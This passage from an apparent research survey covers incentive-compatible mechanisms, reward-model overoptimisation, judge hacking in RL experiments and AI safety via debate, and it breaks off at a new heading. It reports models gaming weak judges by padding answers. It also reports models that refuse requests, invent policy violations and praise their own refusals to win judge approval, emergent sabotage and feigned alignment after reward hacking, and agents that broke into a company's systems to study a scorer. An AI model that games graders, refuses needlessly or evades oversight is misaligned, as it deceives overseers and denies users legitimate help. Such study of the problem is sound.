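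A finished rule is also hard to check. Milionis and Pires study a tester who can examine a rule only by submitting reports and seeing the results. With n participants, the tester needs roughly n/ε queries to distinguish a monotone rule from one that would need at least a fraction ε of its results changed to become monotone. Ruling out a single violation of monotonicity can take about 2ⁿ queries, or roughly a trillion for 40 participants. A test can therefore establish that violations are rare, but a participant who knows where one is can still use it.

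### VCG payments with an approximate rule

Many participants care about outcomes in ways that a single number can't express. The main general method for such participants is the *VCG mechanism*, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each participant reports a value for every possible outcome. The rule chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, called the *welfare*, and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

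Let v_i(o) be the true value of outcome o to participant i, and let w_j(o) be the value that another participant j reports. Under VCG payments, i's benefit from outcome o is

v_i(o) + Σ_{j≠i} w_j(o) + h_i,

where h_i depends only on the other participants' reports. Write W(o) for the first two terms together. Participant i wants W to be as large as possible, and if i is honest, W is exactly what the rule maximises. Lying can't help.

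Now suppose the rule is an approximation that always achieves at least a fraction α of the highest welfare according to the reports. Let W* be the highest possible value of W.

1. If i is honest, the rule finds an outcome with W at least αW*, so i's benefit is at least αW* + h_i.
2. If i lies, the outcome still can't have W above W*, so i's benefit is at most W* + h_i.

The gain from lying is therefore at most (1−α)W*. This bound, like the 2ε bound on gaming an accurate judge, holds however clever the participant is.

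Nisan's survey contains an example that reaches this bound. Two bidders compete for two identical units, and each values one unit at 1.9 and both at 3.1. The best outcome is one unit each, for a welfare of 3.8. An algorithm that first rounds the values down to whole numbers uses 1 for one unit and 3 for two, so it gives both units to one bidder. Welfare is then 3.1, and the winner pays 3.1, which leaves neither bidder with any benefit. If one of them instead claims to value either one unit or two at 3, the algorithm gives each bidder one unit. The bidder who lied pays 1.2 for a unit worth 1.9 and gains 0.7, which equals the gap between 3.8 and 3.1.

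In this example the lie improved the outcome. Nisan and Ronen point out that, under VCG payments, the only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome. But each participant judges "better" using the others' reports. If several of them lie at once, the rule optimises false numbers, and its guarantee no longer applies to true welfare.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful, because W* is a total over all participants. If 100 participants each have about 10 at stake, W* is about 1,000, and a rule with α = 0.99 could let one of them gain 10 by lying, as much as its whole stake. Nisan raises the same objection to "approximate truthfulness" in general. A participant's benefit is a difference between two quantities, and good approximations of both can still give a poor approximation of the difference. A designer may still accept approximate truthfulness where the loss is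 tolerable. *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions* (Kothari, Parkes and Suri, 2005) presents an only approximately strategy-proof auction for many units of one good.

The difficulty of finding a useful lie may not prevent lying. Such a lie has to steer the algorithm to an outcome it missed, but the results showing that this is hard usually concern the worst case, as Nisan and Ronen note, and typical cases may be easy. Finding the lie in the two-unit example takes no sophisticated search.

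### Optimising exactly over fewer outcomes

Honest reporting is again the best strategy if the rule considers fewer outcomes but finds the exact best among them. Such a rule, called *maximal-in-range*, fixes a set of permitted outcomes before seeing any reports and applies VCG payments within that set. No report can produce an outcome outside the set, so the original proof of honesty still works. For example, a seller might decide in advance to sell all the items as one bundle. Finding the highest bidder for the bundle is easy, but with n bidders the resulting welfare may be only 1/n of the maximum.

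*Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) explains that a larger range can contain better outcomes but takes more computation to search. An AI developer who can't evaluate every way of dividing work among agents could pick ten divisions in advance and evaluate those properly. With suitable payments, the agents would have no reason to lie about their costs, but all ten divisions might be poor.

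Nisan and Ronen proved that in *combinatorial auctions*, where bidders can value any combination of different items, VCG payments keep bidders honest only if the allocation rule is maximal-in-range, apart from a negligible set of cases. If the rule also runs in polynomial time, then unless P = NP it will sometimes fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it, because a fast rule must leave some division of the items out of its range. Suppose each bidder wants exactly the share that this division would give it, and nothing else. The rule can't produce the division, so some bidder misses out on an item that nobody else wants. For tasks such as finding the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners, an honest VCG-based rule that isn't exactly optimal can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

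The welfare lost by requiring honesty is clearest in auctions of identical units. If incentives are ignored, Nisan's approximation scheme gets within any ε of the best welfare in time polynomial in 1/ε, even when it can only query bidders' valuations as black boxes. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2010) shows that an honest mechanism with VCG payments can guarantee only half of the best welfare in that setting. If each bidder cares about only a limited number of quantities, the paper's honest mechanism can get within any fixed ε. But its running time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks, and the paper proves that making it polynomial in 1/ε is NP-hard with VCG payments.

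These limits apply to VCG payments, so other methods might avoid them. Randomness helps, for instance. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) mentions a scheme for identical units that chooses the best lottery from a fixed set of lotteries over outcomes and gets arbitrarily close to the best welfare in polynomial time. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2023) presents an objective for which a fast algorithm achieves half of the optimum but, under standard assumptions, no fast strategy-proof mechanism guarantees any fixed fraction of it. The paper describes this objective as artificial. For welfare, it gives an honest scheme that is fast and arbitrarily accurate for a broader class of bidders than the single-minded ones.

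Nisan and Ronen suggest a different remedy, the *second-chance mechanism*. Each participant may submit an appeal with its report, proposing other inputs for the algorithm to try. The mechanism compares the resulting outcomes using the original reports and keeps the best. In the two-unit example, a bidder could honestly report 1.9 and 3.1 and ask the algorithm to try 3 and 3 as well. The algorithm would then find the better division without anyone having lied. This protection is weaker than making honesty a dominant strategy, because it removes the incentive only for lies that the participant has thought of and the mechanism has time to try.

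### Choosing the winner of a debate from selected evidence

Auction theory usually assumes that a participant can report anything, but in a debate the facts limit what each side can submit. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study two debaters who each only want to win, and a judge who can check the evidence they present but doesn't know what else they could have presented.

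In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower economic productivity. Of the 40 relevant historical cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases. The politician has time to check only four from each, and an economist who submits a case that doesn't support her side loses immediately. Both can easily find four supporting cases, so the politician learns nothing just from receiving them.

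The *revelation principle*, which mechanism designers normally use to simplify such problems, can fail here. According to this principle, anything a rule can achieve, another rule can achieve by asking participants for all their private information and then playing their best strategies for them. This assumes that participants can all make the same moves, but an economist's possible submissions depend on the truth. If the politician asked how many supporting cases each economist had, both could say 32, and the four cases from each wouldn't show who was lying. To tell them apart, the rule has to use how much choice each economist has.

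Even a rule that seems silly can do this. The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to find four that fit.

The *random-ranking rule* extends this idea. Before the debate, the judge puts every possible submission by either side into one random order and publishes the order. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set of cases wins, so each debater's best strategy is to submit its highest-ranked available set, whatever the other does. If the stronger side has *a* possible submissions and the weaker side has *b*, the weaker side has the top-ranked one and wins with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is the rule's error.

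The 32 cases contain 35,960 different sets of four, while the 8 cases contain only 70. The error is therefore 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. Asking for several cases at once makes a large difference:

| Cases each side submits | Possible sets from 32 cases | Possible sets from 8 cases | Chance that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
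| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

The rule works much worse when the evidence is more evenly split. With 22 cases against 18, the economists have 7,315 and 3,060 possible sets of four, and the wrong side wins about 29% of the time.

Heckett and Conitzer can do better still if each side knows what the other could submit. Their second rule "highlights" a small random selection of each side's possible submissions. A highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted, and the judge tosses a coin in advance to pick the winner for each pair of highlighted submissions. In the minimum-wage example, each submission has about a 0.45% chance of being highlighted. The stronger side then has about 160 highlighted submissions on average, while the weaker side usually has none or one, so the stronger side can almost always find a submission that beats anything the weaker side could submit. The error is at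 most 0.0035%.

The two bounds also shrink at different speeds. Let r be the stronger side's number of possible submissions divided by the weaker side's. When both sides know each other's options, the smallest possible error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/r. Without that knowledge, random ranking gives an error of about 1/r, and no rule can do much better in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove this with a game in which the stronger side always has all m submissions and the weaker side has a random n of them. The weaker side can choose a submission as if it had all m, and use it if it is available. This happens with probability n/m and makes the contest even, so every rule has an error of at least n/(2m), which is 1/(2r).

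Finding a perfect rule is much harder than finding a good one. A computer can calculate a proposed rule's error in polynomial time, given a complete description of the possible situations. But deciding whether any rule always names the right winner is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. The proof converts a logical formula into a debate that has a perfect rule exactly when some assignment of true and false values to the variables makes the formula true. Random ranking avoids this difficulty because it doesn't look for the best rule.

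Debates can also fail to be monotone, meaning that extra evidence can hurt the side that is right. Suppose the side that should lose holds rock, paper or scissors, and the side that should win holds whichever one beats it. Under the usual rules of the game, the right side always wins. If the side that should win instead holds all three, it can no longer infer the opponent's hand from its own, and every possible rule gives the wrong result in at least one debate in six.

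The guarantees depend on the correct side having more valid submissions and finding the good ones. An economist with a computer can rank 35,960 sets in moments, but if she looked at only 70 of them, she would lose her advantage over an opponent who has 70. When there are too many possible arguments to search, random ranking may favour whoever has more computing power. A false claim with many cherry-picked examples could also beat a true one that rests on a single proof.

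### How far this applies to AI judges

Myerson's lemma requires reports that can be ordered from low to high, and most AI output is free text. A developer could still apply it to a single number within the output, such as a bid for computing time, as long as the rest of the text doesn't affect the result. Chau, Elbassioni and Khonji (2018) point out in *Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Allocation of Electric Power* that monotonicity isn't enough for participants with richer preferences. VCG covers them, but it requires participants to report a value for every outcome. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, calculate that each bidder in a combinatorial auction would have to report about a thousand numbers for 10 items and about a million for 20. Heckett and Conitzer's framework allows any kind of move, but the full rule for their small example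 is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, and no one could write out such a table for essays.

Monotonicity is still useful when the judge scores the work itself rather than claims about it. Suppose a system can hold back but can't fake quality it doesn't have, like the agents that conceal their abilities in the model of Bergemann, Koh and Morris. If the judge never gives better work a worse result, and better work is no harder for the system to produce, then submitting its best work is optimal even without payments. Under the faulty knapsack rule, by contrast, someone could win a place by deliberately making a project slightly worse. This argument assumes that the judge ranks real quality correctly, so it doesn't apply if a system can fake quality by producing work that merely looks better.

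Payments are harder to carry over. During reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract any amount from a model's reward, which looks like a payment. The theory doesn't require the developer to know how much a participant values an outcome, but it assumes that this value and the payments are measured in the same unit. Nisan lists this among his survey's assumptions, along with participants who know their own values and are indifferent to risk. A model trained purely on reward may roughly fit these assumptions. But if earlier training has left a model with some other interest in being approved, nobody knows how much reward would offset that interest. After training, a model whose parameters no longer change receives no reward, so deductions can't affect it, and it will be honest only to the extent that it learned to be.

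The theory also assumes that the designer knows what kind of thing each participant wants, though not how much. An auction bidder, for example, wants the item and wants to pay less for it. With AI systems, the designer may be unsure what participants want, especially when several are copies of one model. A dominant strategy guarantees only that no participant can gain by lying on its own. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 8. The winner normally pays 8, but if the bidders share a goal, the second can bid 0 and the winner pays nothing. Heckett and Conitzer's method likewise requires that each debater want to win. If the economist with 32 cases would rather see her opponent succeed, she can lose on purpose by submitting a case that doesn't support her side, and the judge will name the wrong winner.

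## What happens when models are trained against cheap judges?

In the standard experiment on this question, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens to true quality as a language model trains harder against a learned reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its ratings, and optimised the language model against those. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, and then fell. The score used in training kept rising. This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger reward models gave higher gold scores, while the language model's size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

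Some later experiments replaced the gold model with a check that good writing can't influence, such as running the code. Others replaced the reward model with a language model that reads and grades each answer, as many developers now do. These experiments showed that a curve that rises and then falls is only one of several possible outcomes.

### Errors that a model learns to exploit

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied judges that were wrong in known ways. The task was to explain the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are 124,416 combinations of feature values, few enough for a computer to check them all and find exactly which features determined a decision. An explanation's true score combines precision, the share of cited features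 that determined the decision, with recall, the share of determining features that were cited. An explanation loses points if it is too long or states the wrong decision.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 150 steps against each judge. The exact program also scored every answer, but its scores didn't affect training unless it was the judge. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on access rules it had never trained on. Where the table shows two scores for one judge, they come from two runs:

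| Judge | What it gets wrong | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | May misread which features an answer cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
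| 30% noise | Misreads each feature with probability 30% | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model gamed the sufficiency judge by padding its explanations with unnecessary features. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites only those three gets full marks from both the sufficiency judge and the exact program. If it adds five other features, it still gets full marks from the sufficiency judge, but its precision is 3/8 and its true score is about 0.55. During training, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the judge's score on the unseen rules reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

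The decision-only judge did harm in a different way. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the answers being compared all got the same score and the model had nothing to learn from.

Some judges gave very inaccurate scores without doing measurable harm. The outdated rules underrated the trained model by more than 0.3, but they mostly ranked its answers correctly, and a method that learns from comparisons depends on that ranking.

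Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes from an audit that involves no training. They wrote explanations with known flaws for 60 cases and had the judges score them. A judge's *selection error* is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It was 0.504 for the decision-only judge, no better than tossing a coin, 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.030 for coarse categories. The audit also recorded whether a judge was *optimistic*, meaning that it overrated explanations on average, or *pessimistic*. Let s be the selection error and u the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough to teach the model anything. The true score lost, compared with training on the exact program, was roughly

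1.81 × s × u for optimistic judges, and 0.77 × s × u for pessimistic ones.

An optimistic judge did about 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one for the same amount of misranking. The paper's explanation is that an optimistic judge rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

Pessimistic judges aren't safe, though. The table shows that 15% noise did about as much harm as the sufficiency judge. But a developer is more likely to notice the noise, because the noisy judge gave low scores, while the sufficiency judge gave near-perfect ones.

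The researchers fitted the formula to runs they had already made, then repeated the experiment with different software, other settings and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency judge lowered the true score in all ten of these runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. Optimistic judges again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2, though the interval is wide (1.0 to 10.5). The losses were smaller than in the original experiment, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference. When Phi-3.5-mini started from a better level, 0.764 instead of 0.672, its loss grew from 0.017 to 0.087, so a model may need some skill before it can exploit a judge.

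The audit needs true scores for only a few hundred prepared examples, so it is much cheaper than running the full evaluation throughout training. But it can find only the flaws its designers include in those examples. It caught the padding problem because some of the prepared explanations were padded. No model in the study was larger than 4 billion parameters, and the language-model judge that did no harm was tested in only one run.

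### Larger and more accurate judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems and varied the size of the judge. The judge was another language model, which was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the solution was right. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for the 0.5B model, which got 33% of 200 new problems right before training.

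| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | New problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge held up better. Across families, size alone is a poor guide, since the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. The initial error rate isn't enough to predict the final one either, since three judges started at 27% or 28% and ended at 76%, 86% and 89%.

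Before it fell, accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points for any combination of model and judge. To check whether the judges were responsible, Wang used the same training method but rewarded answers that were correct. The 1.5B model then improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had prevented some real improvement. The 0.5B model showed no clear improvement even with true rewards, so its flat result under the 7B judge is weak evidence that the judge was at fault. The falls to 9% and 2% are stronger evidence that the judges were responsible, because the model stayed at 32% with true rewards.

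Wang found some evidence against the theory that gaming depends on how much more capable the judge is than the model. The 0.5B model with the 3B judge had a larger gap in both size and skill than the 1.5B model with the 7B judge, but it learned to fool its judge 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, however, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy.

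In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and a judge marked each criterion as met or not met. The model was trained for five passes through the data with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. An independent panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results. On ordinary medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

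This modest difference became much larger during training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Medical models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way as the 7B model. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

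Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also rose and then fell when the model was trained against the weak judge. They peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong judge, scores were still rising at the end of training.

The rubrics themselves were also flawed, and using a strong judge didn't fix that. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model gave more complete answers, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In the terms used earlier, the judge approximated the rubric well, but the rubric approximated V poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues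 ran each setup only once, and their panel consisted of language models, which may share some of the judges' blind spots.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of relying on such a panel. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some by scoring immediately and others by reasoning first. They then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Models trained against non-reasoning judges, even those with 14 billion parameters, got high scores from their judges but not from the gold standard. Models trained against reasoning judges, including one with only 4 billion parameters, got high scores from both.

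The trained models had gamed the gold standard too, by learning to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then add an assessment praising the refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gold standard that is itself a language model can therefore show that a judge has been gamed but can't rule it out.

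Making a judge larger may also stop helping beyond a certain size. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to find information in a network of linked facts. Replacing its 8-billion-parameter judge with a 24-billion one improved the results substantially, but going up to 128 billion added little. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores, which fits the finding that overly high scores are the dangerous errors. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can exploit model judges without any training, by crafting inputs that manipulate the verdict.

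### Retraining the judge during optimisation

A developer can also keep correcting a judge while the model trains against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compares three kinds of judge on programming tasks. An exact judge runs each program and checks its output. A frozen judge predicts the result from surface features of the code and never changes. A re-anchored judge starts out the same as the frozen one, but the researchers regularly run some of the programs it has scored and refit it to the results.

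They begin with the simplest form of optimisation, which generates N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the judge's score P and the true score G both follow a bell curve, are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and have correlation ρ. Then

G = ρP + √(1−ρ²) Z,

where Z is random error unrelated to P. The selection looks only at P, so the error in the chosen candidate averages out to zero, and its expected true score is ρ times the expected highest P. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore delivers half the improvement of an exact judge, however many candidates there are. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never makes the result worse.

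Real judges can do worse than this because their errors follow patterns. In a test with short programs built from six operations, the true score of the exact judge's choices rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. The score of the frozen judge's choices peaked at 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. This collapse didn't occur in a larger test with about 10 billion possible programs, where the weak judge's choices levelled off. A stronger learned judge's choices were still improving at 4,096 candidates, but by then they were worth only 59% as much as the exact judge's.

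The researchers then ran three kinds of adaptive search, which repeatedly modify a program to raise its score, for 300 steps on 100 tasks. One could detect when the judge had been refitted and would move to programs unlike those already checked. The frozen judge overrated the final programs by 0.26 to 0.28. The re-anchored judge overrated them by at most 0.04, even against the search designed to evade it.

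The programs improved less than the accuracy of their scores. Against the evasive search, re-anchoring raised the true score from 0.206 to 0.279, while searches guided by the exact judge reached about 0.6 or more. Against the simplest search, re-anchoring brought no improvement. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to a flaw in that search, which compared new programs with an outdated score and got stuck.

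Their most realistic experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 400 steps on Python problems. The learned judge began with 1,600 programs that the researchers had run. In two of the four runs they refitted it every 25 steps using 10% of the model's recent answers, labelled either by running the tests or by asking another language model. The scores below are averages over the last 25 steps, except for the final column:

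| Reward during training | Reward at the end | True score at the end | Highest true score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Judge refitted to a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Judge refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every answer | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Under the frozen judge, the model ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens (short pieces of text). Refitting the judge to real test results kept most of the performance of full testing and required running only about a tenth as many programs. Refitting it to another model's verdicts helped less, because those verdicts were off by 0.32 on average.

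Even the model trained on real test results fell from 0.687 to 0.460, so gaming can't explain the whole decline under the frozen judge. Comparing the final true scores is fairer, and the model trained against the frozen judge still did far worse than the others. But each row is a single run, and the learned judge was deliberately crude.

How the correction is done also matters. Reddy and Karmakar tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of code it couldn't run. Adjusting its scores to match the average test result at each score level reduced its error on typical programs by about 30%. But this adjustment never changes the order of the scores, so the judge still picks the same programs. It also raised the scores of the programs the judge had overrated most, increasing its error on them from 0.52 to 0.76. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made it less accurate overall. It helped to train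 a small additional model on the test results, using features of the code as well as the judge's score.

The choice of programs to check can matter as well. In the large artificial test, checking 300 programs that the judge picked was more useful than checking 3,000 random ones. On human-written Python code this advantage disappeared, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models based on human feedback slows overoptimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round. Sometimes a specific fix is enough. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a set of test environments for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages, which caused the judge to accept them wrongly. Adding a check on the messages' style stopped this in the follow-up experiments.

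### Noticing the decline during training

Developers who can't prevent gaming may still be able to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs neither the judge nor the panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and measure how likely the model is to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The more likely they are, the more the model has learned what the rubric requires. Under the weak judge, this measure peaked midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Like anything else in the training record, the signal can't reveal every hack. It presumably works when the model understands the rubric better than its judge does.

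Reddy and Karmakar had less success with a warning signal. Each time they refitted their judge, they measured how far its scores had been from the test results. They expected this error to rise and fall with the amount of gaming, but the correlation was only 0.06.

Researchers can also look for gaming in the answers themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases to test whether a detector finds the resulting behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty judges, describes such an experiment, in which models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. An AI agent that investigated the runs without access to the judge flagged all six. Planted biases may be easier to detect than natural ones, and six cases are too few to estimate how often such an agent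 would miss gaming.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to game its judge may also start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used specially written documents or prompts to teach a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. The training had not directly rewarded these other behaviors.

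Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training and preventing the cheating both worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was also effective. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour. The environments were realistic, but the researchers had made cheating more likely by telling the model how to do it.

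In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. The agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

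## Does debate make honesty win before a judge who cannot follow the whole argument?

The judges in those experiments had to find every fault in an answer on their own. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which is rewarded for finding faults, and leaves the judge to settle one small point. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

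Suppose Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the season and many other places, but the debate follows one line of argument until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob has already beaten her first answer.

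The full case for an answer is a tree of claims, each with its own supporting claims and objections, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path can be good evidence about the whole tree if both sides choose their moves well. In the board game Go, for example, an amateur can't judge a professional's move but can see who wins when two professionals play on from it. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

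Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Theorists want the debate protocol to guarantee both *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that Alice can win by being honest whenever the claim is true, whatever Bob does. Without it, the protocol would reject some good work. Soundness means that Bob can win by being honest whenever the claim is false, whatever Alice does. Without it, a system could gain by lying.

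### Finding one wrong step in an enormous argument

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many of the numbers from 0 to 63 are prime. The answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She must give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the count he thinks is wrong. Her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob picks |
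|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 63 |

After six rounds, Alice is claiming that 63 is prime. The judge has only had to add pairs of numbers, and can now see that the claim is false by checking that 63 is 7 × 9. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all numbers with up to 100 digits takes about 330 rounds and still ends with a single check. If Alice had said 18 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

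The same method works for every problem in *PSPACE*, the problems a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. If a computation uses s bits of memory, the memory can be in at most 2ˢ states. A computation that repeats a state loops forever, so one that finishes takes at most 2ˢ steps. Alice says what the memory contains at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half of the computation is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After about s rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out. With 100 bits of memory, the computation could take 10³⁰ steps, but the debate takes about 100 rounds.

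Irving and colleagues prove the result by counting the moves in the debate. A polynomial-time judge alone can solve the problems in P. An adviser who proposes a solution lets the judge solve those in NP. Letting an opponent reply extends the range again, because the judge can confirm that a proposal survives every possible objection. Each further round extends the range by another level, and if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE.

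The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of a million simple logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, then 3 more for its two inputs and its output. For a circuit of any size, the judge reads log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. The paper proves that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no debate can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

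These proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the example with 10³⁰ steps, Alice has to know what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob has to know which half contains the error. The halving method can also fail if the computation involves chance, because Alice can choose the random events. Each coin toss she reports may be plausible even though the whole sequence is wildly improbable, so Bob has no single wrong step to find. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy, and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in the class. They hoped it showed that the systems' abilities would limit debate before the judge's did.

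### Flaws that neither side can find

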